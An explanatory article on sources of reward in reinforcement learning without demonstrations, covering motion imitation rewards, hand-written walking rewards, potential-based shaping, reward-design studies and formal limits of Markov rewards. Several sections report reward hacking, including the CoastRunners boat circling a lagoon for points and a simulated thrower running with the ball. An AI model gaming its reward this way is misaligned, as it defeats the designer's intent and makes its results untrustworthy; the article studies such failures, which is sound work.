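# Sources of supervision in reinforcement learning without demonstrations

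## What demonstrations supply and what is missing without them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that acts in some environment, improves by trial and error. The agent receives a number called a reward for its actions, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more frequent. Engineers have used the method for game-playing programs, walking robots and language models. In every case something has to produce the reward, which is harder than it sounds because a goal such as "walk across the room" has to be turned into a number the algorithm can learn from.

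A demonstration is a recording of a person or another controller doing the task well. Other sources of supervision, such as formulas that engineers write by hand or the judgements of people who watch the agent, all have to replace something that a demonstration would have provided.

### The learning loop

*DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018), a system for animating characters in a physics simulator, includes a humanoid that must learn to walk. It weighs 45 kg and is 1.62 m tall. Its state is a list of 197 numbers, mostly the positions, rotations and velocities of its body parts. Its action is a list of 36 numbers that set target angles for the joints. The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions from what it observes. Here it is a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs an action thirty times a second. After each action, the simulator computes the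 body's new state, and the network uses it to choose the next action.

One recorded run of states and actions is a trajectory. The sum of the rewards along it, usually with later rewards discounted, is the return. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ the reward at step $t$ and $T$ the last step. The expectation averages over all the trajectories the policy might produce, since both the choice of actions and their results can be random. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward counts now. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and thirty steps a second, a reward one second ahead keeps about 74% of its value, and a reward ten seconds ahead keeps about 5%.

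To improve the policy, Peng and colleagues ran it many times and compared the return that followed each action with the return a second network had predicted from the state where the action was taken. Actions that did better than predicted became more likely. This procedure never specifies the right action, so a good state can influence the policy only after the agent has reached it by chance.

This is why the timing of rewards matters. A sparse reward arrives only at success. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) gives the example of a case where most moves bring no immediate feedback and the reward depends on the final outcome. For the walker, a sparse reward might be 1 for crossing a line ten metres away and 0 otherwise. An untrained humanoid topples almost at once, so every run scores 0 and the scores give no basis for favouring one run over another. A dense reward gives feedback at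 most steps. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual fix, which is to replace the all-or-nothing signal with the negative distance to the goal. Falling forwards then scores better than falling backwards, but the walker is also rewarded for diving at the line.

Even a reward at every step does not necessarily guide the agent. In a textbook exercise from *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), an agent on a grid receives −1 in every square until it reaches an exit. The return measures how long the trip took, but each step earns the same −1 whether it takes the agent towards the exit or away from it.

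### Three ways to learn from a recording

The most direct way to use demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which needs no reward. It trains the policy to predict the action the demonstrator took in each recorded state. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and recorded commands as a typical measure of error. The amount of data needed varies considerably. According to the survey, adapting the general-purpose robot model π0 to a new task takes roughly 5 to more than 100 hours of recordings, while OpenVLA, a comparable model, needed 10 to 150 demonstrations for tasks on one type of arm.

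The classic weakness of cloning is compounding error, which *Learning When to Stop* (2026) traces back to work of the late 1980s. A small mistake puts the agent in a state that the demonstrator never visited. The policy has no example to follow there, so its next action is worse and takes it even further from the demonstrated states. A cloned walker that acts thirty times a second and makes an unrecoverable mistake in one action out of a thousand, on average, has a 45% chance of falling within twenty seconds. More recordings of flawless walking do not necessarily help, because they don't show how to recover from a stumble. Cloning also handles disagreement between demonstrators badly. If half of them pass a chair on the left and half on the right, a policy trained to minimise squared error can average the two and walk into the chair.

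Motion capture demonstrations record a body's poses but not the joint commands that would make a simulated humanoid adopt them, so they contain no actions to copy.

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from the behaviour to a reward that would explain it, and then trains a policy on that reward. The trouble is that many rewards explain the same behaviour, as Yu and colleagues point out. Somebody who walks briskly to a door might want speed, or the door, or the least effort per metre. A reward of zero everywhere "explains" the walk too, since under it every behaviour is equally good. A common way to narrow the choice is the maximum-entropy method, which assumes that the demonstrator produces a trajectory $\tau$ with probability

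$$p(\tau) = \frac{\exp(R(\tau))}{Z}$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the total reward along the trajectory and $Z$ scales the probabilities so that they sum to one. A walk worth 2 points more than another is then about seven times as likely to turn up in the recordings. Training adjusts the reward until the recorded walks come out as probable as possible. This picks out a reward that fits the data. It cannot show that the demonstrator had that reward in mind.

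With motion capture there is a shortcut: reward the agent for looking like the recording. *DeepMimic* did this with a formula. At every step the simulator compares the character with the matching frame of the clip, and the imitation reward adds up four scores, with a weight of 0.65 for joint angles, 0.15 for the positions of hands and feet, 0.1 for joint velocities and 0.1 for the centre of mass. The score for joint angles is

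$$r^{p}_t = \exp\left[-2\sum_j \lVert \hat{q}^{\,j}_t \ominus q^{\,j}_t \rVert^2\right]$$

where the term inside the sum is the squared angle, in radians, between joint $j$ in the clip and joint $j$ in the simulation. If each of a dozen joints is off by 6 degrees, the score is about 0.77; at 11 degrees it drops to about 0.41. The policy still has to discover by trial and error which commands produce the poses. Walking took 61 million steps of practice, more than three weeks of simulated time, from a clip 1.26 seconds long.

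The formula had costs. The character had to keep pace with the clip, the measure of similarity was itself hand-designed, and Peng and colleagues had not shown that the approach worked with large libraries of motion. *AMP* (2021), short for Adversarial Motion Priors, replaced the formula with a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell recorded movement from the policy's movement. It looks at two consecutive states and puts out a number $D$, which training pushes towards 1 for recorded pairs and towards −1 for the policy's own. The policy then earns

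$$r^{\text{style}} = \max\left[0,\; 1 - \tfrac{1}{4}(D-1)^2\right]$$

which is 1 when the discriminator takes the movement for a recording, 0.75 when it is undecided and 0 when it detects the policy. No frame-by-frame match is necessary, so a designer can add any task reward and leave the character free to choose its own timing. *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* carried the method over to a real four-legged robot with a few seconds of motion capture from a German Shepherd.

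Rewarding a policy for resembling demonstrated movement is still standard practice. In *Learning Whole-Body Humanoid Locomotion via Motion Generation and Motion Tracking*, Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2026) expanded about five minutes of human movement to about an hour by varying the obstacles, then trained a *DeepMimic*-style tracker on the result. A generative model uses observations of the terrain to repeatedly generate the next half-second of movement for the tracker to follow. Their Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot, climbs onto a 75 cm box and jumps down.

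### Success, path and manner

A recording of someone crossing a room shows what counts as success (reaching the other side), how to achieve it (shift the weight, swing the leg, catch the fall) and what manner of movement is acceptable (upright, with little arm movement). These are separate kinds of information, which is easy to miss because the recording supplies them together. Peng and colleagues ran experiments that separate them, though mostly with throws, kicks and flips instead of walking.

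Demonstrations can teach a movement without defining success at a task. A humanoid trained only to imitate a baseball pitch hit a randomly placed target in 5% of trials. Adding a task reward for hitting the target raised this to 75%. For a spinning kick at a target, the same change raised the success rate from 19% to 99%. The clips showed excellent technique but not where the target would be. Similarly, a humanoid trained only to imitate a walking clip walks convincingly, but in whatever direction the recorded person went. To make theirs steerable, Peng and colleagues had to add a reward for speed in a commanded direction.

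The path is less visible, because a recording can supply it in more than one way. *DeepMimic* used its clips both for the reward and as starting points. Each practice run began from a random moment in the clip, so a character learning a backflip sometimes started upside down in mid-air. When Peng and colleagues made every run start from the same initial pose, the character never learned the flip. It made a small backwards hop and stayed upright. Its return was 0.730 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.791 for the version that did flip, so anyone reading only the scores would have missed the difference. In another variant they let runs continue after a fall, and some characters learned to lie on the ground and mime the motion there. Neither change affected walking much (0.974 at worst, against 0.980). The pose reward scores every step, which seems to provide enough of a path for a movement as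 forgiving as walking. Most of these figures come from a single training run each, though Peng and colleagues saw the same behaviours in repeats. A walker with no clip and only the sparse reward at the finish line does much worse, because it keeps falling and scoring 0.

Without a recorded manner, the agent finds its own. When Peng and colleagues trained the thrower on the task reward alone, it learned to run at the target with the ball still in its hand. It succeeded in 93% of trials, compared with 75% for the version that threw properly. This is a mild case of reward hacking, in which an agent scores well through behaviour the designer did not intend. The kicker did worse on the task reward alone, hitting 55% of its targets compared with 99% with the clip. Its recording had therefore been supplying path as well as manner, but the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came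 from each.

Walkers show the same gap. *Reduced-Order Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Demonstration-Free Humanoid Locomotion* (Liu and Lau, 2025) reports that training on forward speed alone produces gaits that are often jerky or unstable. Zhang and colleagues observe that humanoids trained on hand-tuned rewards tend to rely on their legs and make little use of the upper body. They can still cross difficult ground, however. In *T-GMP*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared methods on seven kinds of difficult terrain, and a policy trained without recorded motion succeeded in 80% to 95% of attempts. Adding a standard AMP discriminator raised the rate on a narrow beam from 80% to 87% but lowered it on descending stairs from 86% to 83%. Guo and colleagues argue that a fixed style penalises deviations that difficult terrain requires. Their own version, in which the style depends on the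 terrain, reached 94% or more on all seven terrains. For walking, a well-engineered reward can evidently supply success and path, but it supplies manner less reliably, and even a recording supplies manner only for conditions like those in which it was made.

### When there is nothing to record

Some simulated bodies have no living counterpart to record. *DeepMimic* included a Tyrannosaurus and a dragon, for which artists drew the key poses of a walk by hand. This works, but it requires a skilled artist who already knows what the movement should look like. Human recordings can be used for other bodies of roughly human build. Peng and colleagues copied the joint angles of a run to a simulated Atlas robot almost four times as heavy as their humanoid. A policy trained from scratch on those angles scored 0.846, while the humanoid's policy scored 0.013 on Atlas without retraining. Liu and Lau avoided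 recordings by first training a toy walker, a mass on two springy legs, to move at a set speed, and then rewarding the full humanoid for a similar gait. The toy walker's gait serves as a kind of demonstration, although its controller was trained without any.

In other cases, demonstrations can be recorded, but doing so takes a lot of work. Guo and colleagues built each type of terrain inside a motion-capture studio and recorded people crossing it. The transferred movements had floating feet and excessive tilt, so the researchers trained a separate expert policy for each terrain to correct these errors. Each new type of terrain requires new recordings and another expert policy.

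There are also tasks that no person can perform. The dragon has 94 action values to set thirty times a second, which nobody can do by hand. People can perform other tasks, but not as well as the designer would like. Yu and colleagues note that an agent trained purely to mimic people is limited by the number and quality of demonstrations, whereas an agent that learns by trial and error can outperform its teachers. Trial and error instead requires some way to tell better from worse. *Physical AI* recommends reward-based training where outcomes are easier to judge than actions are to label. This is true of many tasks, such as the backflip, which most people can recognise even if they could never do one.

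The judgments can come from several sources. Yu and colleagues sort rewards by whether people or AI models provide them. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey centred on language models, makes a similar distinction. It describes human feedback as well grounded but expensive, and automated feedback as cheap to scale but less certain to match what people want.

| Source | Who or what produces the signal | Form of the signal |
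|---|---|---|
| Written reward | A designer, before training | A formula that gives a number, often at every step |
| Automatic check | A verifier: a program such as a test suite or an answer checker | Pass or fail, usually at the end |
| Goal state | A person who picks a target state or examples of success | Reached or not, or a distance to the target |
| Human comparison | A person who watches two pieces of behaviour | A choice of the better one, from which a reward model learns to predict scores |
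| Human correction | A person who supervises the agent as it acts | A takeover, a corrected action or a rating |
| Pretrained model | A language model or a vision-language model | A score, a preference or the code of a reward formula |
| Intrinsic reward | The agent, from its own experience | A number for surprise, novelty or control over the surroundings |

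## Rewards written by hand

A designer with no recording of a walk can try to describe good walking in a reward formula. The formula is usually a weighted sum in which each term scores one property of the movement, such as speed, posture or effort. Listing the terms is fairly easy, but weighting them is harder because the agent learns only from the total.

### The terms of a walking reward

Yu, Turk and Liu (2018), in *Learning Symmetric and Low-Energy Locomotion*, trained simulated characters to walk without motion capture. At each step, the character received

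$$r = w_v E_v + E_u + w_l E_l + E_a + w_e E_e$$

The speed term $E_v$ is minus the gap between the target speed and the average speed over the last two seconds. $E_u$ penalizes tilting or turning the torso, and $E_l$ penalizes drifting sideways. $E_a$ is a fixed bonus for every step on which the character has not fallen. $E_e$ is minus the size of the joint torques, a rough measure of effort. For a humanoid with a target speed of 1.5 m/s, the weights on speed and drift were both 3, the weight on effort was 0.3, and the bonus for not falling was 6.

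These numbers have a large effect on what an unskilled walker learns. Standing still incurs a penalty of 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 per step, which leaves 1.5 of the bonus. The humanoid that eventually learned to walk used an average torque of 6.2, so walking at exactly the target speed yields about 6 − 0.3 × 6.2 = 4.1 per step. Walking yields more reward, but only for a character that can already walk. At 33 actions a second, an attempt that ends in a fall after one second yields at most 137, while standing for five seconds yields about 250 (ignoring discounting and the torque needed to stand).

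Changing a weight to fix this tends to cause trouble elsewhere. With a bonus of 4, standing still would lose 0.5 per step, so a character that could not yet walk would do best to fall immediately and end the run. With an effort weight above about 0.7, walking would add more in torque penalties than it removed in speed penalties, so even a skilled walker would do better to stand still unless it found a gait that used less torque. Designers usually keep the effort weight low to avoid this, but Yu, Turk and Liu observe that it then has almost no effect. When they gave a simpler two-legged character ordinary training with a weight of 0.4, it learned to stand still or fall slowly. With a weight of 0.1 it walked, but jerkily, and used about three times the torque of the character trained with their full method (5.96 against 2.01).

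Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, used a speed term that never goes negative. Their simulated robot, the MIT Humanoid, earned

$$10\,\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert v - v_{\text{target}} \rVert^2}{0.5}\right)$$

A speed error of 0.5 m/s earns 6.1 points, an error of 1 m/s earns 1.4, and an error of 2 m/s earns almost nothing, so a robot far below the target speed gets hardly any reward for speeding up a little. The reward also includes some penalties for strain and jerkiness, and up to 5 points for an upright body, 2 for keeping it at a height of 0.6 m, and 4 for symmetrical, straight legs. A robot can collect all 11 of these extra points by standing still, which is more than the maximum for speed. The symmetry term also discourages walking, because it is highest when the two legs have the same angles at the same moment,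 and in a stride one leg is ahead of the other.

Without the posture terms, the robot ran with its legs turned inward, probably for sideways stability, and this gait worked badly in fast turns. Adding the terms straightened the legs, but the policy maximised the posture terms very quickly and ended up scoring slightly lower on the original reward terms.

| Property | Yu, Turk and Liu, humanoid walking | Jeon and colleagues, running with posture terms |
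|---|---|---|
| Speed | −3 per m/s of error | Up to 10, plus up to 5 for the turning rate |
| Posture | Penalties for tilting and turning | Up to 5 for upright, up to 2 for height |
| Falling | Bonus of 6 for each step without a fall | Penalty of 100 |
| Effort | −0.3 × torque | −0.0001 × squared torque, plus penalties for abrupt commands |
| Symmetry | A separate training loss | Up to 4 for matching, straight legs |
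| Foot contact | No reward; the policy senses it | No reward; the policy senses it |

Liu and Lau note that designers commonly reward regular patterns of foot contact, but neither of these designs does. Jeon and colleagues instead gave the policy a clock signal that repeats once a second, which helped it settle into a rhythm.

Yu, Turk and Liu took symmetry out of the reward altogether. They imagined a walker in front of a mirror: in a mirrored pose, it should do the mirror image of what it would otherwise do. The training algorithm minimises the departure from this rule,

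$$L_{\text{sym}} = \sum_i \left\lVert \pi(s_i) - \Psi_a\big(\pi(\Psi_o(s_i))\big) \right\rVert^2$$

where $\Psi_o$ swaps left and right in the state and $\Psi_a$ does the same for the action. A standard measure of gait symmetry needs at least one full stride, so a reward based on it would arrive late. The mirror rule can be checked at a single moment, and it doesn't require the two legs to be in the same position. It also allows for an uneven load: a humanoid carrying 10 kg in its right hand learned an asymmetric gait to compensate. On the two-legged character, adding the loss reduced the difference between the legs' average torques, on an index where 0 means none, from 0.113 to 0.015.

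### Walking from reward and a curriculum

Even with sensible weights, an untrained character earns more reward by standing still than by trying to walk and failing. Yu, Turk and Liu solved this problem with a curriculum, a sequence of practice conditions that become harder. An invisible spring-like device attached to the pelvis pushed the character forward and stopped it from toppling sideways. They weakened the device in stages during training. To reach the next stage, the character had to stay balanced for six seconds and earn at least 70% of the return it had reached with full help. The second requirement was necessary because a character could pass the balance test by standing still.

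The design of the help mattered a lot. In another version, two walls kept the character from falling sideways and gradually moved apart during training. The character learned to lean on a wall, and it leaned further as the gap widened, until it fell.

With the spring device and the mirror loss, characters learned in 4 to 15 hours of computation, using 10 to 30 million steps of practice. With nearly the same reward formula, a two-legged character walked at 1 m/s and ran at 5 m/s with both feet leaving the ground. A four-legged one trotted at low speed and either trotted or galloped at high speed, depending on the random starting point of training. The humanoid swung its arms when running but hardly at all when walking. This was a strong result in 2018 for a method that used no recordings, although Yu, Turk and Liu judged the movement less natural than animation based on real-world data. The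 style of movement also depended partly on the body, since the humanoid hopped when they made its legs much stronger.

By 2025 and 2026 the balance had not changed much. Liu and Lau credit a 2025 project by Tianhu Peng, Lingfan Bao and Chengxu Zhou with producing natural humanoid walking from rewards based on biomechanics, but they still describe such rewards as highly sensitive to their weights and prone to producing odd movements. The remaining weakness is mostly in the style of movement, since policies such as the one Guo and colleagues trained without recorded motion can already cross difficult ground.

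### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

A designer can also help an agent that has just started learning by adding rewards for partial progress, which is called reward shaping. The agent can sometimes collect these rewards without completing the task. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes an agent that had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first the agent was rewarded for riding towards the goal and not penalised for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. On each lap it collected the reward while heading towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back. Years later, an agent in a racing game similarly looped through checkpoints to collect points.

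Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with a short corridor. The agent starts three squares from the last square before the goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, except the final step into the goal, which gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every step along the corridor towards the goal. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so going forward and back again gives a total of 1. An agent that walks straight to the goal gets 106, but one that first paces back and forth a thousand times gets 1,106, so with no discounting and no time limit, the best policy is to pace forever.

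The remedy is to penalize lost progress at the same rate. The designer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and the agent receives the change in potential as an extra reward. In the corridor, the potentials can be −9, −6, −3 and 0, with 0 at the goal as well. A step forward then adds 3 and a step back subtracts 3.

| Behaviour | No shaping | Bonus for steps forward | Potential-based shaping |
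|---|---|---|---|
| One step forward | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| One step back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Forward and back again | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |

Pacing now costs exactly what it did without any shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this works in general. For a move from state $s$ to state $s'$, the extra reward is

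$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over a trajectory of $T$ steps, the discounted extras add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left[\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \gamma^t\Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

In this telescoping sum, every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the final state has a potential of 0, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. In a task that never ends, discounting shrinks the last term to 0 if the potentials are bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1. In the corridor, $-\Phi(s_0)$ is 9, the difference between 97 and 106.

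The agent's behaviour has no influence on where it starts, so shaping shifts the return of every policy by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. The same reasoning applies from any later state. If $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following a given policy from then on, the shaped version is

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

The subtracted number is the same for every action, so the best action stays the best. The equation holds for any policy, so near-best policies also stay near-best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other addition except a rescaling of the original reward can change which policy is best.

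The condition on the final state is easy to get wrong. Suppose a walker starts 10 metres from a finish line, the reward for crossing it is 1, and the potential is minus the distance to the line. With no discounting, a walker that covers 3 metres and then falls receives 3 for progress. If the fall ends the run, the fallen state must have potential 0, so the walker receives another 7 for falling. This brings the total to 10, the same as for a walker that crosses the line, so only the reward for crossing separates them. If the designer instead leaves the fallen walker's potential at −7, the walker keeps a net reward of 3 for diving forward and falling.

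The proof concerns the best policy, not how quickly the agent finds it. The ideal potential would be the best return obtainable from each state, but a designer who already knew those returns would have little need for training. For a grid in which moves succeed 80% of the time, Klassen describes an approximation equal to minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that for several learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect as using the potentials to initialize the agent's estimates of return. The potential is in effect a first guess that experience then corrects, and a poor guess can slow learning.

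Jeon and colleagues tested this on their running robot by converting the three posture terms into potentials. Over ten training runs per method, the potential form learned only slightly faster than the alternatives and reached a slightly higher score on the basic terms. Its results had a variance between runs of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for ordinary posture rewards. The potential form also straightened the robot's legs. The main benefit was easier tuning, because changes to the weights had much less effect.

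Jeon and colleagues had to depart from the theory because using the discount factor $\gamma$ in the shaping formula made training unstable. One possible cause is that, at 100 actions a second, posture changes little from one step to the next. If its potential rises from 0.900 to 0.905 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the extra reward is 0.99 × 0.905 − 0.900, or about −0.004, so the robot is penalized for improving. They set $\gamma$ to 1 in the shaping formula and kept discounting elsewhere. This made learning faster and more stable but gave up the exact guarantee.

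### A simple model in place of a recording

Shaping rewards progress but specifies very little about how a walk should look. Physics can supply some of that detail. Jeon and colleagues describe earlier work by Green and others, who computed a library of gaits for a simplified body and then rewarded a two-legged robot for following them. Liu and Lau's toy walker, the mass on two springy legs, is another example of this approach.

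The toy walker moves in a vertical plane and has four degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move. Its policy sets only the torque at each hip, and its reward depends only on forward speed. It reached a stable gait after about 500,000 training steps. Liu and Lau then ran it for 2,000 steps. At each step they recorded five numbers, none of them for knees, arms or torso: the height of the body's centre and the horizontal and vertical position of each foot relative to it.

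The full humanoid has 21 powered joints. While it practises, a discriminator looks at the same five numbers and estimates the probability $D$ that they came from the toy walker. The humanoid earns a bonus of

$$r_{\text{im}} = -\log(1 - D)$$

which is 0.69 when the discriminator is undecided and 2.3 when it is 90% sure that it is looking at the toy walker. The bonus and the reward for speed each get a weight of one half.

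Liu and Lau compared this humanoid with one trained on speed alone, at 4 m/s, which would be a run for a person. They measured how far each strayed from the toy walker's movements. The bonus cut the squared error by 44% on average over the five numbers. The reduction was 71% for body height and 62% for the right foot in both directions, but for the left foot it was only 24% horizontally and 2% vertically. Only this humanoid had been rewarded for resembling the toy walker, so its smaller error shows that the imitation worked, but not that the gait is natural.

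The evidence at 1 m/s is weaker. Liu and Lau trained the toy walker only for 4 m/s and used the same recording for both speeds. Their plots show the slower humanoid following the toy walker more closely than the speed-only version does, but they give no error figures because the dynamics at the two speeds differ too much. All the tests were simulated on flat ground, with a humanoid that could not move sideways or turn. That restriction removes much of the balance problem, which Yu, Turk and Liu needed a special force to solve. The method therefore replaces the recording in a narrow setting, and nobody has yet shown that five numbers are enough for a humanoid that can fall in any direction.

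### How designers choose their rewards

Most of the weights above came from trial and error. Jeon and colleagues adjusted the weights of their basic terms until the robot ran reasonably well, and then tuned the posture terms. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 24 experts how they had designed their most recent reward, and 92% said they had used trial and error. They then studied the rewards this process produces.

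The test was a game called Hungry Thirsty, played on a grid of 16 squares with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and should spend as many of them as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The designer chooses four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. One simple correct choice is 1 whenever the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise.

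In a study by Booth and colleagues, thirty experts each chose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings, aiming to train the best agent they could. Of these experts, 53% wrote a reward whose best policy was not the intended one. They tended to rate how good each situation was, whereas the algorithm adds the ratings up over time. In an invented example, being hungry and thirsty scores −1, being hungry but not thirsty scores 0.5, and not being hungry scores 1. These scores rank the situations sensibly, but adding them up can favour an agent that never eats. If food and water are in opposite corners, a round trip might consist of ten steps of eating (10 points), six thirsty steps to the water (−6), and a drink and six steps back (3.5), for a total of 7.5 points in 23 steps. An agent that stays at the water and drinks for 23 steps earns 11.5.

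A reward can also suit one training set-up and fail in another. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, and 68% of the experts wrote rewards that overfit. In separate computer experiments, they ranked rewards from a pool of 5,196 for the game by how well the trained agents avoided hunger. The rankings were largely uncorrelated when they changed the discount factor, the learning rate or the algorithm. This makes published comparisons harder to trust, since a new algorithm may look worse only because somebody tuned the reward for the old one. For the same reason, a table of reward weights for walking may not produce the same walk in a different training set-up.

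Reward design in applied work resembles that in the four-number game. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight simple checks for errors in a reward and found flaws in nearly all the published rewards for self-driving cars that they examined. According to Booth and colleagues, every publication in that survey used a reward designed by trial and error.

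Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, accept that the usual cycle of training, watching and editing can eventually produce a usable reward, but object that it is slow and requires expertise in reinforcement learning that many people who understand the task lack. They propose using human comparisons to correct a written reward. Other researchers have language models write the reward formula.

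### Tasks that no reward can express

Besides being hard to find, the right reward formula may not always exist. In their standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto state the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies Markov rewards, the standard kind, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. It defines a task as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies from better to worse, or an ordering of trajectories, and proves that each kind includes some tasks that no Markov reward can express.

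One counterexample has two states, both of which the agent visits, and two actions, A and B. The task is to use A in one state and B in the other, either way round. If both acceptable policies are optimal, then A and B are both optimal in each state, so using A everywhere or B everywhere is optimal too. No assignment of rewards to single steps avoids this. Another example is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If its state is just its position, the reward for a step can't depend on which way it moved before.

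Mirror symmetry in walking has the same structure. A symmetric walker can do many different things with its left leg, as long as it does the mirror image with its right. Whether an action is acceptable in one pose therefore depends on what the policy would do in the mirrored pose. A designer can't use a Markov reward to accept every symmetric policy and no others, but can use a separate loss, such as Yu, Turk and Liu's, to compare the policy's actions in the two poses.

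Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, there were some sets that no reward could express. Rewards could express a larger share of the sets when every acceptable policy had to beat every unacceptable one but the acceptable ones didn't have to tie. They also gave an efficient method for finding a suitable reward or determining that none exists. The method needs a finite environment and an explicit list of the acceptable policies, neither of which is available for a humanoid with continuous joint angles.

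Adding memory to the state resolves some of the counterexamples. If the state of the agent on the grid includes its previous direction, a reward function can reward the agent for repeating it. Walking rewards already use past information in this way. Yu, Turk and Liu's speed term, for example, uses a two-second average. However, the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length, which makes learning harder.

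Even with memory, the designer still needs to know which environments the agent will act in. Abel and colleagues proved that a reward can express a task in each of several environments even when no single reward expresses it in all of them.

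## Why a written reward invites gaming

Characters trained on hand-written rewards have stood still to avoid falling, and a simulated cyclist has circled its starting point to collect points for progress. There are general reasons to expect such failures. The agent learns about the task only through one number, and training favours whatever behaviour raises that number, even when the designer did not intend it. Without demonstrations, training also has no recorded behaviour to keep the policy close to conduct that somebody has already found acceptable. If this argument is right, writing the reward by hand concentrates the risk in one formula, where a single mistake can spoil the whole result.

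Learning from one number per step does not fully explain why a written reward invites gaming. *DeepMimic*'s humanoid also learned from one number per step, but that number depended on a recording of the whole body. Designers without recordings can guide training in other ways, such as Yu, Turk and Liu's symmetry loss and curriculum, and most of them also watch the result and edit the reward. These methods help only with problems the designer has thought of or noticed, whereas a recording of a walk contains many details of posture and timing that nobody had to think of.

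### The racing boat

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case of reward hacking, by an agent trained on the computer game CoastRunners. Players in this boat race earn points by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race, so they included the game in an internal benchmark.

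The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course normally.

As an invented example, suppose the course has 20 targets worth 10 points each, and a boat that finishes it in 100 seconds ends its run with 200 points. The lagoon is 20 seconds from the start, with four targets on the way, and each circle there takes 10 seconds and earns 30 points. If a run can last at most 120 seconds, the boat has time for ten circles and scores 40 + 300 = 340. A bonus for finishing would have to exceed 140 points for racing to score higher. With a limit of 240 seconds, it would have to exceed 500.

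The agent can move all the way from racing to circling without planning to, through small changes that each raise its score. A racing boat that circles twice on its way can still finish in time, and it gains 60 points. Each further circle earns 30 points and loses about 20 that the boat would have earned by racing.

DeepMind (2020) treats the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. With potential-based points for progress along the course, circling would have earned the agent nothing, but the designer would still have needed a reward for finishing. OpenAI lists learning from demonstrations as one remedy, reasoning that the vast majority of people would try to finish the race.

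### When two rewards can conflict

Leaving something out of a reward does not always cause trouble. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when improvement under one reward can make things worse under another. They call two rewards hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that the rewards rank in opposite ways:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

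Here $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under the two rewards. A tie under either one does not count as a conflict.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy reward that counts the attic and the bedroom but leaves out the kitchen is unhackable, because the kitchen is never worth more than a room the proxy counts. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic (1 point) above cleaning the other two rooms (0 points), while the owner prefers two clean rooms to one. A proxy that gives 1 point for each room can also be hackable or unhackable when the rooms have different values. If they are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, the proxy is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy wrongly ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen.

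The safe cases depend on the robot either cleaning a room or leaving it. If it can also act at random, the proxy that ignores the kitchen can favor the worse policy. Cleaning the attic with probability 0.6 and doing nothing else scores 0.6 on that proxy and gives the owner 0.6 points. Cleaning the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleaning the kitchen scores only 0.5, although it gives the owner 1.5 points. Skalse and colleagues proved that such conflicts are almost unavoidable. Over all policies, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

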